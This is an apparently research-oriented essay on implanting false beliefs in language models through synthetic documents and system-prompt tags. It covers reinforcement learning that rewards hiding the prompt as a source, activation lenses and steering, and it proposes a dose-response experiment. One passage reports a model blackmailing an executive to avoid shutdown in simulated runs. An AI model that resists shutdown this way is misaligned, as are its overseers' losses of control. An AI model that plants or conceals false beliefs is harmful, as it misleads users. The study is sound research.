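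Models may already have a mechanism that such training could use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", with an instruction to either follow or ignore it, then asked where Paris is. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on this task, they found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. When the prompt contained no instruction, setting the activations along this direction to one value made the model answer "England", and setting them to another made it answer "France".

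The fine-tuned model gave both answers correctly for 83% of questions when the researchers controlled it this way. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary chat model, which had never trained on the task. Training on tagged facts might teach a model to move along this direction whenever it sees the tag, which would explain why 100 facts had such a large effect. This too would be a general disposition, but it would govern which answer the model gives rather than which claims it believes. Nobody has checked whether tag training changes this direction.

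The tag-trained model does more than repeat the fact, which counts against the objection. When the tag gave a false founding date for Apple, a version built on another small model, OLMo-2-7B, invented a 2006 rebranding campaign to explain away the company's Californian origins. Models trained on ordinary synthetic documents also invent supporting details, but those documents were full of such details, so a model that had learned only to write in their style would supply them too.

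Resistance to push-back is also weaker evidence of belief than it seems. The tag stays in the system prompt throughout the conversation, so a model that always obeyed it would never give way. The models that Slocum and colleagues only prompted did give way when challenged, even though the prompt was still there. Tag training evidently adds something to ordinary prompting, but this could be either belief or firmer obedience.

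### Rewarding the model for not citing its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to remove the citations with reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question about a tagged fact, and a second language model read each response, including the reasoning. A response earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the fact and never named the tag or system prompt as the source, and 0 otherwise. Training made a response more likely if it scored above the average for its question. The training mixture also included ordinary questions, on which the model earned rewards for matching the original model's answers.

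This raised belief rates on unseen facts, and the model matched the single-fact models on some tests. For claims from the two public datasets, versions of three different models reached belief rates of 74% to 100% without citing the prompt. The drop for news articles and policy documents also mostly disappeared.

The reward was almost the same as the measure, which makes the result hard to interpret. Before this stage, a citation was a useful sign that the model regarded the fact as something it had been told. Afterwards, the model would leave the citation out whether it believed the fact or had learned to hide its source. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the reward could have changed what the model mentions without changing how much it believes. They tested the model on kinds of question they had not rewarded, but this shows only that the behaviour generalised.

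The failed attempts show how much the belief score can differ from actual belief. At one learning rate that was too high, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 100%. With an earlier reward that gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt, the belief rate reached 95%, but 78% to 93% of the believing responses cited the prompt.

On the harder tests, the successful run made the model somewhat better at resisting push-back but slightly worse on questions that assumed the true fact. If the reward had mainly deepened belief, both scores should have risen.

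Even after this stage, the tag did not work quite like an order. In a simulated office, the 27-billion-parameter model could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. With no stated goal, it did so in 11 of 60 runs. This rose to 23 when the system prompt gave it the goal of putting results before ethics, but only to 14 when the tag stated the same goal as a fact about the assistant. If the model simply obeyed anything in the tag, we would expect a larger effect, although the wording differed and the numbers are small.

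### Reading the model's activations as words

The model's behaviour could not show whether it believed the facts, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined its activations with a Jacobian lens. This method translates activations into words, unlike truth probes, which learn a direction from labelled statements. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find what a model is disposed to say, including things it never says in its response.

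Let h be the activations at some middle layer. A small change to h alters the activations at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. It differs from text to text, so the method averages it over many texts to get a single matrix J for each layer. The lens then computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Jh estimates what h contributes to the final layer, and norm rescales it. The model's output matrix W gives every token a score, which softmax turns into a probability. The most probable tokens are the ones that these activations tend to make the model say across many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" appeared among them when Claude played a character other than itself. These tokens might therefore reveal whether a model is only pretending to accept an implanted fact.

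Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". Their list had 15 English words and 35 Chinese ones, because Qwen's activations produce both. They took this count just after the model had processed the fact, before it received a question, and averaged it over layers 16 to 28.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity reading |
|---|---|---|
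| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on a single fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Trained on a single fact | False facts implanted in other models | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |

The original model's reading of 0.534 means about one falsity word for every two lists of ten. Training on a fact's own documents lowered the reading to the level of a true fact, as we would expect if the model had stopped treating the fact as false. If the 0.006 is an average over all 25 single-fact models, then even if one fact accounted for all of it, that fact's reading would be only 0.15. Slocum and colleagues' truth probes still classified the most egregious implanted facts as false, so the two methods may not measure the same thing.

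The reading of 0.324 shows that the single-fact models could still flag other falsehoods. It is lower than the original model's 0.534. If the two sets of facts were comparable, the difference might arise because document training can make a model more likely to accept false claims in general.

Tag training also affected statements outside the tag. For a standard set of untagged false statements in the system prompt, the reading fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. Inside the tag, it fell from 1.46 to almost zero. The tag therefore accounts for only part of the change, and the rest looks like a weaker tendency to flag any false statement in the system prompt. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so a mismatch between the lens and the trained model doesn't explain them.

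### What a low falsity reading can miss

A model that accepts whatever is in the tag could also have a falsity reading near zero. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) points out that the lens cannot distinguish absent information from information that is present but unused. The lens is built from the effects of activations on the model's output, so it barely registers anything without such an effect. If tag training stops the model's knowledge of the truth from influencing its answers, the lens may miss that knowledge even though the model still has it.

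Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour can bypass the representations that the lens reads, and following the tag may be well practised after half a million documents. The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the result can depend heavily on which words the researchers count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the lens to predict when a model would produce a particular marker. A standard readout ranked a case with the marker above one without it 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. A longer word list raised this to 72%.

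Sutradhar and Roger checked their readings against behaviour by rebutting the models twice in conversations about 80 false facts. The original model, which had the highest falsity reading, maintained the false fact after both rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations. The tag-trained model did so in 47%, and in 55% after reinforcement learning. Across models, a lower falsity reading went with firmer belief.

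Within the tag-trained model, however, a fact's falsity reading did not predict how often the model maintained that fact (rank correlation 0.03). The model abandoned its facts in about half of the conversations, although the lens had shown little sign of doubt about any of them beforehand. The doubt may have arisen only when the user objected, or the lens may have failed to detect it.

After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to abandon the facts with higher falsity readings. When a fact it never held was compared with one it sometimes held, the never-held fact had the higher reading 79% of the time. The lens was therefore most informative in the model whose answers had become hardest to trust, and its readings suggest that the reward had left some disbelief in place.

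## An experiment that could separate the explanations

No experiment so far has tested the dose, the plausibility of the fact and the credibility of the documents in all combinations. Slocum and colleagues varied all three, but they changed the documents' credibility at only one dose and never used more than 40,000 distinct documents per fact. A better experiment would test all the combinations, with up to ten times as many documents, and interfere directly with the suspected credibility screen.

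### Why the doses must go higher

Suppose belief in two facts follows these curves, where d is the number of documents:

Curve A: belief = d / (d + 100,000)

Curve B: belief = 0.5 · d / (d + 30,000)

Curve A approaches 100%, so enough documents would implant the fact, whereas curve B can never pass 50%. Slocum and colleagues used the first four doses in the table.

| Documents | Curve A | Curve B |
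|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 2,000 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| 40,000 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 130,000 | 56.5% | 40.6% |
| 400,000 | 80.0% | 46.5% |

Before the curves meet at 40,000 documents, they are less than four points apart, and the fact with the lower plateau has the higher curve. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 1,300 independent answers from each model at 10,000 documents, but only about 30 at 400,000. Collecting more answers at 40,000 would not help, because the curves are equal there.

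Drug trials often use curves of this form and have the same problem. Wellhagen, Hamrén and colleagues (2020), in *Dose-Response Mixed Models for Repeated Measures*, simulated trials with doses of up to 100 mg. When the drug needed 128 mg to reach half its maximum effect, the trials could not estimate the curve reliably, and the estimated maximum became very uncertain. The highest dose seemed to be the most informative. A sweep that stops at 40,000 documents is in a worse position with curve A, which needs 100,000 to reach half its plateau.

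Aletti, Flournoy and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation under the Emax model*, describe the best way to place three doses on such a curve. The observations are split equally between the lowest dose, the highest dose and one in between. If the lowest dose is zero, the highest is b and the half-maximum dose is k, the middle dose should be bk/(b + 2k). With a maximum of 400,000 documents, that is about 67,000 for curve A and 26,000 for curve B. Because the best middle dose depends on k, a researcher who doesn't know k should spread the doses out. Aletti and colleagues also prove that if a straight line fits the results better than any curve of this kind, the usual method gives no estimate of the plateau. This could easily happen in a short sweep where belief is still climbing.

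### Facts, doses and repeated runs

The experiment could use 96 false facts, 24 at each of four levels of prior plausibility. The unedited model's probabilities would set the levels, at roughly one in ten, one in a hundred, one in 10,000 and one in a million. Each fact would get seven doses, from 400 to 400,000 documents, with each dose about three times the last. Six facts per level would get two extra runs at every dose, with new random seeds, bringing the total to 1,008 runs.

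Most of the runs use new facts because results probably vary more between facts than between repeated runs on the same fact. When Nutter and colleagues trained the same behaviour into a chat model with three random seeds, it scored 37.6, 39.6 and 38.8 out of 100. If plateaus vary between facts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest gap between two levels that the experiment could reliably detect would be 40 points with four facts per level and 16 points with 24.

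At the prices Slocum and colleagues report, the documents would cost about $77,000 if Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote them and $15,000 if GPT-4.1 Nano did. Training would take about 85 billion tokens, including as many ordinary web pages as generated documents. The number of distinct prompts used to generate the documents should grow with the dose, or the largest corpus would mostly be repetitive.

OLMo 3 would suit this experiment because its developers have published its training data and its checkpoints, the versions saved at successive stages of training. Researchers could count how often the pretraining data contradicted each fact, and implant facts before or after the model learned to chat.

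They should fit the results in log-odds as well as in belief rates. Zhang, Pradhan and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Bias Reduction Methods in Binary Emax Model for Reliable Dose-Response Estimation*, use this equation for yes-or-no outcomes:

log-odds = E₀ + E · d / (D + d)

E₀ is the log-odds before any dose, E is the largest possible rise, and D is the dose that produces half that rise. The usual fitting method can fail when the curve is nearly flat or when every response at some doses is the same. Both are likely here, since it is possible that none of the answers will agree with an implausible fact at low doses. Zhang, Pradhan and Zhao recommend a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. The researchers can also read the model's probability for each answer instead of counting answers, which would reveal a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000.

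### Four scores instead of one

A single belief rate would not show where a fact gets lost, so the experiment needs four scores:

- **Storage:** how much training raises the log-probability of sentences stating the fact, minus the rise for similar falsehoods that the documents never mention
- **Recall:** answers to direct questions, without written reasoning
- **Indirect use:** tasks that the model cannot finish without taking a position on the fact, such as code that has to set an oven's temperature
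- **Resistance to challenge:** whether the model keeps the fact when it compares the true and false accounts, critiques a passage or faces two rebuttals

The critique test needs a control because asking the model to find an error implies that there is one. The model should also critique passages that state true facts. If it rejects the inverse square law as readily as the false inverse cube law, its answers show compliance with the request rather than a judgement about gravity.

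Facts that the model learned in pretraining should also go through all four tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that checking whether document training worked is essentially the same problem as checking whether any model holds a belief. Scores on genuine knowledge therefore set the ceiling for implanted facts. If the model maintains only 85% of its true beliefs after two rebuttals, 85% is the highest score to expect for an implanted fact on that test.

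### Separating the kinds of dose

Adding documents changes both the text the model is trained on and the number of training steps. Smaller sets of runs, on perhaps six facts per level, could separate the effects of these two changes and of the other kinds of dose.

| Kind of dose | Range | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unique documents | 400 to 400,000, each read once | Whether more training on varied text is enough |
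| Repetitions | 4,000 documents, read 1 to 100 times | Whether more steps help without new text |
| Learning rate | A third to three times the usual rate, on 40,000 documents | Whether larger steps can replace more documents |
| Adapter rank | 1 to 512, then all the weights | Whether the adapter limits the change |
| Size of the weight change | The finished adapter, multiplied by 0.5 to 3 | Whether training found the right change but made it too small |

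Training on 4,000 documents 100 times takes as many steps as training on 400,000 documents once. If the larger set works better only for implausible facts, the reason could be that implausible claims need corroboration or that the model has memorised the smaller set. Comparing the model's loss on the training documents with its loss on new documents about the same fact would help to distinguish these explanations, because memorisation would lower the loss much more on the training documents.

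The last row matters because multiplying a finished adapter involves no further training, so a screen that works during training cannot affect it. If such a screen kept the fact out, the adapter should contain little of it to amplify.

In one case, Nutter and colleagues found that a trained tendency appeared only after they enlarged the weight change. They trained an adapter on bad medical advice using Qwen3-14B's base model, the version before chat training, then added it to the chat model. At normal strength, 0.13% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful, compared with 15.8% at three times the strength. For an adapter trained on risky financial advice, increasing training from one pass over the data to three made one of its two matrices 44% larger, but the model still gave no harmful answers at normal strength. A researcher who had varied only the amount of training might have concluded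 that such training could not make the model give harmful answers.

Those adapters changed the model's general behaviour rather than its belief in a fact. Scaling up an adapter can also damage the model. When Nutter and colleagues scaled up an adapter trained directly on the chat model, the model's answers became incoherent much sooner, and coherence on the medical data was below 80% at 1.25 times the trained strength.

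### Confounds and controls

Implausible facts differ from plausible ones in several other ways, and each difference could produce resistance, or the appearance of belief, by itself.

| Confound | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary training text | Pretraining also contradicts many absurd claims more often | Vary absurdity and the number of contrary passages separately |
| Surprising true events after the cutoff | The false version can seem likelier than the truth | Implant both versions, in separate models |
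| Coherence of the false world | Absurd facts may have more contradictory universe contexts | Match the contexts for contradictions, and write incoherent ones for some plausible facts |
| Rare words | An unexpected word can spread into unrelated answers | Match the words' probabilities, and ask related questions where the word would be wrong |
| General damage | High doses can make a model accept or garble anything | Test other knowledge, made-up entities and general ability at every dose |
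| Evasive documents | The model writing them may hedge about absurd claims | Check that a sample of documents states each fact plainly |

The hardest confound to remove is pretraining text that contradicts the implanted claim. Such text is plentiful for the plausible claim that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1777, but there is probably none that directly contradicts the absurd claim that some obscure beetle weighs as much as a car. The researchers could look for pairs like this in which the unedited model gives both claims the same prior probability. If resistance depends only on how far the edit must move the log-odds, both claims should have the same dose-response curve.

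*Shades of Zero* (2025), which examines how language models distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, offers a way to make these measurements. It compares the surprisal a model assigns to a phrase with how often the phrase's word sequences occur in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. It averages surprisal over tokens so that long phrases don't look unlikely just because of their length. But counting word sequences misses indirect contradictions, such as those between the beetle claim and what the model has read about insects. If the beetle claim resisted implantation more than the date claim, that conflicting knowledge could be the cause, without any credibility screening.

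Events after the knowledge cutoff partly avoid this problem. Slocum and colleagues mention the fall of the Assad regime, a true event to which the model may have assigned a lower probability than to the regime's survival. An experiment could implant the fall in one model and the regime's survival in another. The two claims would differ in prior probability, but the original training data would contain no reports directly contradicting either. If the fall took more documents to implant, the cause would have to be its implausibility to the model, because the claim is true.

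Rare words can inflate measured belief instead of reducing it. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a model that learned from a text linking the colour vermilion with joy, then brought up vermilion when asked about the colours of other things. Such spillover occurred when the model had given the word a probability below about one in a thousand before training. A model trained on cubic gravity should therefore also be asked how a lamp's brightness falls with distance. Brightness follows an inverse square law, so answering "cube" would suggest that the model had picked up a word and not a law of gravity.

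### Measuring a discount in documents

A disclaimer changes a document's credibility without changing the fact, but the drop in belief is a poor measure of its effect, because belief can fall more for some facts than for others even when the disclaimer weakens every document equally. A better measure is how many more documents it takes to restore the same level of belief. In the toy model, if a disclaimer makes every document 15% less effective, every fact needs 1.18 times as many documents (1/0.85). The ratio is also the same for every fact under diminishing returns, if returns diminish equally for all of them.

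Researchers would train models on different numbers of marked and unmarked documents, and compare how many documents it takes to bring each fact to the same level of belief.

If only distance matters, the ratio should be 1 for every fact. A ratio above 1 that is the same for all facts would mean that the model discounts disreputable sources regardless of the claim. A ratio that grows as facts become less plausible would be the best evidence for graded discounting, and a marked corpus that never reaches 50% would point to a strict screen. The disclaimer should only label the document a fabrication, without stating the true fact, and the unmarked documents should carry a neutral note of the same length.

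### Interfering with the screen

If a screen causes the resistance, weakening the screen should raise belief without adding any documents. Researchers could do this with a variant of preventative steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Developers use preventative steering to keep traits such as sycophancy out of the weights, because training changes the weights less to produce a trait that the vector already supplies. Here the vector would represent scepticism, and could be the difference between the model's average activations on documents introduced as fabrications and on the same documents introduced as accurate.

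The two explanations predict opposite results. Under credibility screening, subtracting scepticism during training should make the model learn more from the documents, and adding scepticism should make it learn less. In the toy model, more surprising text produces larger training steps. If the vector raises the log-odds of the false answer by 5 throughout training, a fact that would normally reach 50% ends at 4% once the vector is removed. If the vector lowers the log-odds by 5, the same fact ends at 73%.

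The two effects could cancel out if both are present, so a further set of runs should use a vector that leaves the training loss about the same. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model's use of a text can change without its loss changing. If such a vector raised the plateau for implausible facts, a weak edit would be a poor explanation for their resistance to implantation.

Steering can have side effects even after researchers remove the vector. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that preventative steering with sycophancy and hallucination vectors changed how three models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. Refusals can change a belief rate, so the experiment should count them separately.

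To test whether the model screens facts as it answers, the researchers would leave training unchanged and steer the finished model towards "true". This steering may be too easy to make a good test. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along a mass-mean truth direction reversed the models' true-or-false labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. If steering makes a model call everything true, the label it gives cubic gravity is not evidence of a hidden belief.

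A higher plateau under steering would not be enough to show that screening caused the plateau. By Bigelow and colleagues' equation, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a plateau of 50% to 88%, whatever its cause. The researchers should therefore apply the same steering to false facts they never implanted and to plausible false facts they did. If screening suppresses a stored fact, steering should raise its log-odds more than it raises those of the comparison facts.

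The researchers could use the Jacobian lens to find a narrower target than a general truth direction. They would identify the direction in a middle layer that most increases the lens's score for words such as "false", and remove it while the model answers. The lens would then show little falsity whether or not the model's belief had changed, so only the four scores could show a change in belief. When the researchers measure falsity without removing the direction, they should give every model the same text. Sutradhar and Roger did something similar in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where they used text from their tag-trained model to test models that rejected the fact.

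The researchers could also start with that tag-trained model, train it on ordinary documents about the cube law without the tag, and compare it with a model first trained on equally many documents about true facts. If the general disposition to accept facts carries over to training, the tag-trained model should need fewer documents, especially for the least plausible facts.

### Implanting facts before chat training

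Researchers usually implant facts in chat models, which developers have already trained to give truthful answers. If that training created the credibility screen, a fact implanted before the training might avoid the screen. Testing this directly would mean repeating the chat training after every implant.

Nutter and colleagues' October 2026 work on grafting offers a shortcut. They train an adapter on the base model and add the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. Because the chat model itself is not trained on the documents, a credibility screen that exists only in the chat model cannot act during training, though it could still act when the model answers.

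The grafting experiment used five false facts in Qwen3-14B. The table compares grafting with training the chat model directly and stopping when belief was about the same. The last column again measures reality drift, and a smaller gap means more drift.

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false facts | General ability and tool use | Gap between real and made-up entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 79% | 87 points |
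| Chat model, fully trained | 93% | 64% | 67 points |
| Chat model, stopped early | 84% | 66% | 60 points |
| Grafted from the base model | 82% | 78% | 81 points |

Grafting raised belief by 72 points while shrinking the gap by only seven, which shows that a model can accept false facts without becoming much more credulous in general. A rising dose-response curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is becoming more credulous.

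The results give no sign that chat training creates a screen against learning false facts. If it did, implantation should have worked better in the grafted model than in the fully trained chat model, but it worked worse. This is weak evidence, because moving an adapter to a different checkpoint may weaken its effect. The averages also don't show whether grafting helped the least plausible facts more than the others.

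The new experiment could correct for the lost effect by adjusting the grafted adapter's strength until plausible facts reach the same belief rate as in the chat model. If implausible facts then had a higher belief rate in the grafted model than in the chat model, that would point to screening learned in chat training. Equal rates would leave open the possibility of screening learned in pretraining, since the base model would have it too. Grafts may need more repeated runs, because Nutter and colleagues' scores for one grafted behaviour ranged from 28.0 to 42.8 across three seeds.

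Comparing OLMo 3's checkpoints would show when credibility screening appeared, if it exists. Nutter and colleagues have already moved adapters for an animal-welfare behaviour between these checkpoints. Only the adapter from before chat training kept the model's preferences coherent, while those from later stages all made them less coherent to a similar degree. Repeating the comparison with false facts would show whether resistance to implantation jumps at the same point.

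A few facts should still go through the full process of implantation followed by chat training, but a low score at the end would be ambiguous, because chat training can erase what documents taught even when the lesson is not implausible. Nutter and colleagues tested a 120-billion-parameter model that was trained on documents about good values and then given chat training. Its developers reported that it committed blackmail in 0% of simulated tests before chat training, and Nutter and colleagues measured 31.5% afterwards.

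### Deciding in advance what would count

The researchers should set their rules before seeing any results. They could count a curve as level if the last step, from 130,000 to 400,000 documents, adds less than 0.5 to the log-odds while belief is still below the ceiling set by genuine knowledge. This step adds 0.24 on curve B and 1.1 on curve A, and the toy model predicts a gain of about 1.1 even when belief is already high.

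A gap between the plateaus of two plausibility levels would count as real if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and as negligible if the whole interval lay within 20 points of zero. With 24 facts per level and the spread assumed above, the interval would extend about 11 points on either side of the estimated gap.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Insufficient edit strength | Implausible facts catch up at high doses, or when the rank, learning rate or weight change increases. Disclaimers don't change the number of documents needed. |
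| Strict screening during training | Storage and recall level off early for implausible facts, and no kind of dose raises them. Reducing scepticism during training does. |
| Graded discounting | Implausible facts reach the same plateau, but disclaimers raise the number of documents needed, and raise it most for the least plausible facts. |
| Screening while answering | Storage and recall match those of plausible facts, but resistance to challenge levels off lower. Steering restores it more than it raises belief in other falsehoods. |
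| Compartmentalisation | Belief is high in text that resembles the training documents and low elsewhere. Removing the documents' markers closes the gap. |

The last row requires some runs without the usual tag at the head of each document, and others with an instruction to pretend. The tag may weaken the effect of training. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments on the chat model, adding a tag cut the score for one trained behaviour from 40.5 to 12.4, but the score for another only from 77.2 to 67.8. If tags affect implausible facts more than plausible ones, the tag in the standard pipeline could account for some of the implausible facts' apparent resistance.

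The researchers would need to try the other kinds of dose before treating a lower plateau as evidence of screening. A higher plateau after steering would be evidence of screening only if the plateaus for other falsehoods rose less.

Several results would leave the matter undecided. Curves for implausible facts might still be rising at 400,000 documents, or the model's other knowledge might break down before the curves levelled off. Easing the adapter's limits and reducing scepticism might also each close part of the gap. In that case the researchers should apply both changes at once. If the two gains added up in log-odds, weak edits and credibility screening would probably both be contributing. If either change alone achieved as much as both together, they might be acting on the same mechanism, and the experiment could not show whether that mechanism was screening or weak editing.
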